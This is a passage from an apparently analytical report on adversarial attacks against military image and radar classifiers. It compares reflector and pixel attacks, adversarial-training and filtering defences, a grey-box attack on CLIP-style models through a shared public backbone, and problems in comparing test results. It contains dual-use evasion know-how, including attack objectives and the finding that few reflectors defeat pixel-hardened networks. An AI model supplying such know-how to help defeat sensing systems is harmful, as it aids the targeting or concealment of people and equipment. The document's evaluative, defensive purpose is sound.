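Reflectors face a different practical limit, which is their brightness. In the scattering-model study, reflectors were normally no brighter than the brightest point on the vehicle. Allowing them to be half a decibel brighter raised the success rate of a single reflector from 46% to 69%. Radar software often rescales an image to its brightest point, so a strong reflector darkens everything else. A brighter reflector can therefore partly make up for less careful placement, though this has been shown only in simulation so far.

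### Defences against an attacker who knows them

Civilian research has made real but incomplete progress. The best CIFAR-10 models have robust accuracy above 70%, but still misclassify roughly a quarter of the attacked pictures. AutoAttack calculates its white-box attacks against the finished model, but its set of methods is fixed, so an attack designed for a particular defence may do better. Civilian defences against patches, such as SAC and PAD, also had mixed results against informed attackers.

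Hardening against one kind of attack may also do nothing against another. Peng and colleagues trained one copy of a radar network on images with simulated reflectors and another on images with altered pixels:

| Attack in the test | No defence | Trained on reflectors | Trained on pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| One reflector | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Three reflectors | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
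| Pixel changes of up to 4 steps | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

The network trained on pixel changes was almost as vulnerable to reflectors as the undefended one. Training on reflectors helped against them but made pixel attacks much more effective. A laboratory that tests only pixel attacks could therefore approve a network that three metal reflectors might defeat.

The allied FACTUAL study avoided this problem by training on both kinds of attack, but its results look even more doubtful when compared with the Chinese ones. Its network recognised about 99% of images with three reflectors, compared with 46% in the Chinese test, and did better against pixel changes of up to 8 steps than the Chinese network did against changes of up to 4. FACTUAL's method may be better, but weak test attacks are still the more likely explanation.

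The evidence for filtering has a similar gap, because the attacker did not know about the filter. Smoothing the image with a median filter reduced the success rate of an iterated pixel attack from 54% to 8%, averaged over the eight networks, but an attacker who knew about the filter would probably succeed more often. The filter reduced the success rate of three reflectors only from 87% to 63%.

In allied tests with informed attackers, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Strathclyde, adversarial training helped but did not solve the problem, as in civilian research. There are no allied tests of informed attacks on patch defences, alarms or combined sensors.

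### Models that match pictures with text

Vision-language models such as CLIP turn a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$ and a caption $t$ into another list $h(t)$. To classify a vehicle, the software picks the caption whose list points most nearly in the same direction as the picture's. An attacker can use the same gradients as before to search for a change that favours the wrong caption:

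$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\leq\varepsilon}\ \cos\big(g(x+\delta),h(\text{“truck”})\big)-\cos\big(g(x+\delta),h(\text{“tank”})\big).$$

Anyone can download some of these models. If a defence laboratory retrains only the last layer, as TNO did in one experiment, $g$ stays the same as in the public version. An attacker who does not know the new layer could then calculate a change $\delta$ that moves $g(x+\delta)$ as far as possible from $g(x)$. This would be a strong grey-box attack on a system that its owner might think is secret.

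Larger models that describe a scene in sentences are harder to score. If an altered picture makes the model write "a vehicle under trees" instead of "a tank", the answer is still true but no longer useful to the operator. In its experiment with CLIP, TNO covered parts of pictures but did not attack the model, so the results do not show how well such models would resist an opponent's attacks when identifying military targets.

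### Why the numbers are hard to compare

Military test sets are small compared with civilian ones such as CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images. At that size, chance can move a result of 60% by about one percentage point either way. The American reflector study tested each network on 100 images, where a result of 78% is uncertain by about eight points, and FFI tried its generated patterns on six frigates. This uncertainty could easily hide real differences between allied and civilian models.

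Robust accuracy also depends on the number of labels. On CIFAR-100, a companion to CIFAR-10 with 100 kinds of object instead of ten, the best robust accuracy in early 2025 was below about 45% with the same attack budget. Most radar tests use ten vehicle types and FFI's ship classifiers used two, so their scores should look better than those of a system that has to distinguish a hundred vehicles. In the Chinese radar tests, attacks usually caused each vehicle type to be mistaken for only two to five others. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, although a commander would care far more about a tank mistaken for a truck than about a T-62 tank mistaken for a T-72.

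The same pixel budget means different things for different sensors. A change of 8 steps alters sunlit grass at a brightness of 120 by 7%, but dark ground at a brightness of 20 in a radar image by 40%. Sonar images have yet another scale. Civilian budgets are therefore a poor guide to how easily an analyst would notice a change in a radar or sonar image, or how much equipment an opponent would need to produce it.

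Armed forces do not disclose the models they use. Public tests use downloadable networks such as YOLO and ResNet, while a fielded system may use a related network or a very different one. The transfer results give reason to expect attacks to be weaker against a very different network, but outsiders cannot check this.

Two studies of the same kind of target may still report different quantities. The abstract by Liang and colleagues reports a 13.46% increase in attack success rate across distances. This figure is the difference between the detector's average precision against the best earlier camouflage (15.99%) and against the new one (2.53%). No formula converts this difference into the share of cars hidden, or into the American study's success rate, which subtracts vehicles that a pattern exposes. Comparing the two studies would require testing both patterns on the same pictures with the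 same detector, and publishing the number of vehicles found with and without each pattern at a stated threshold.
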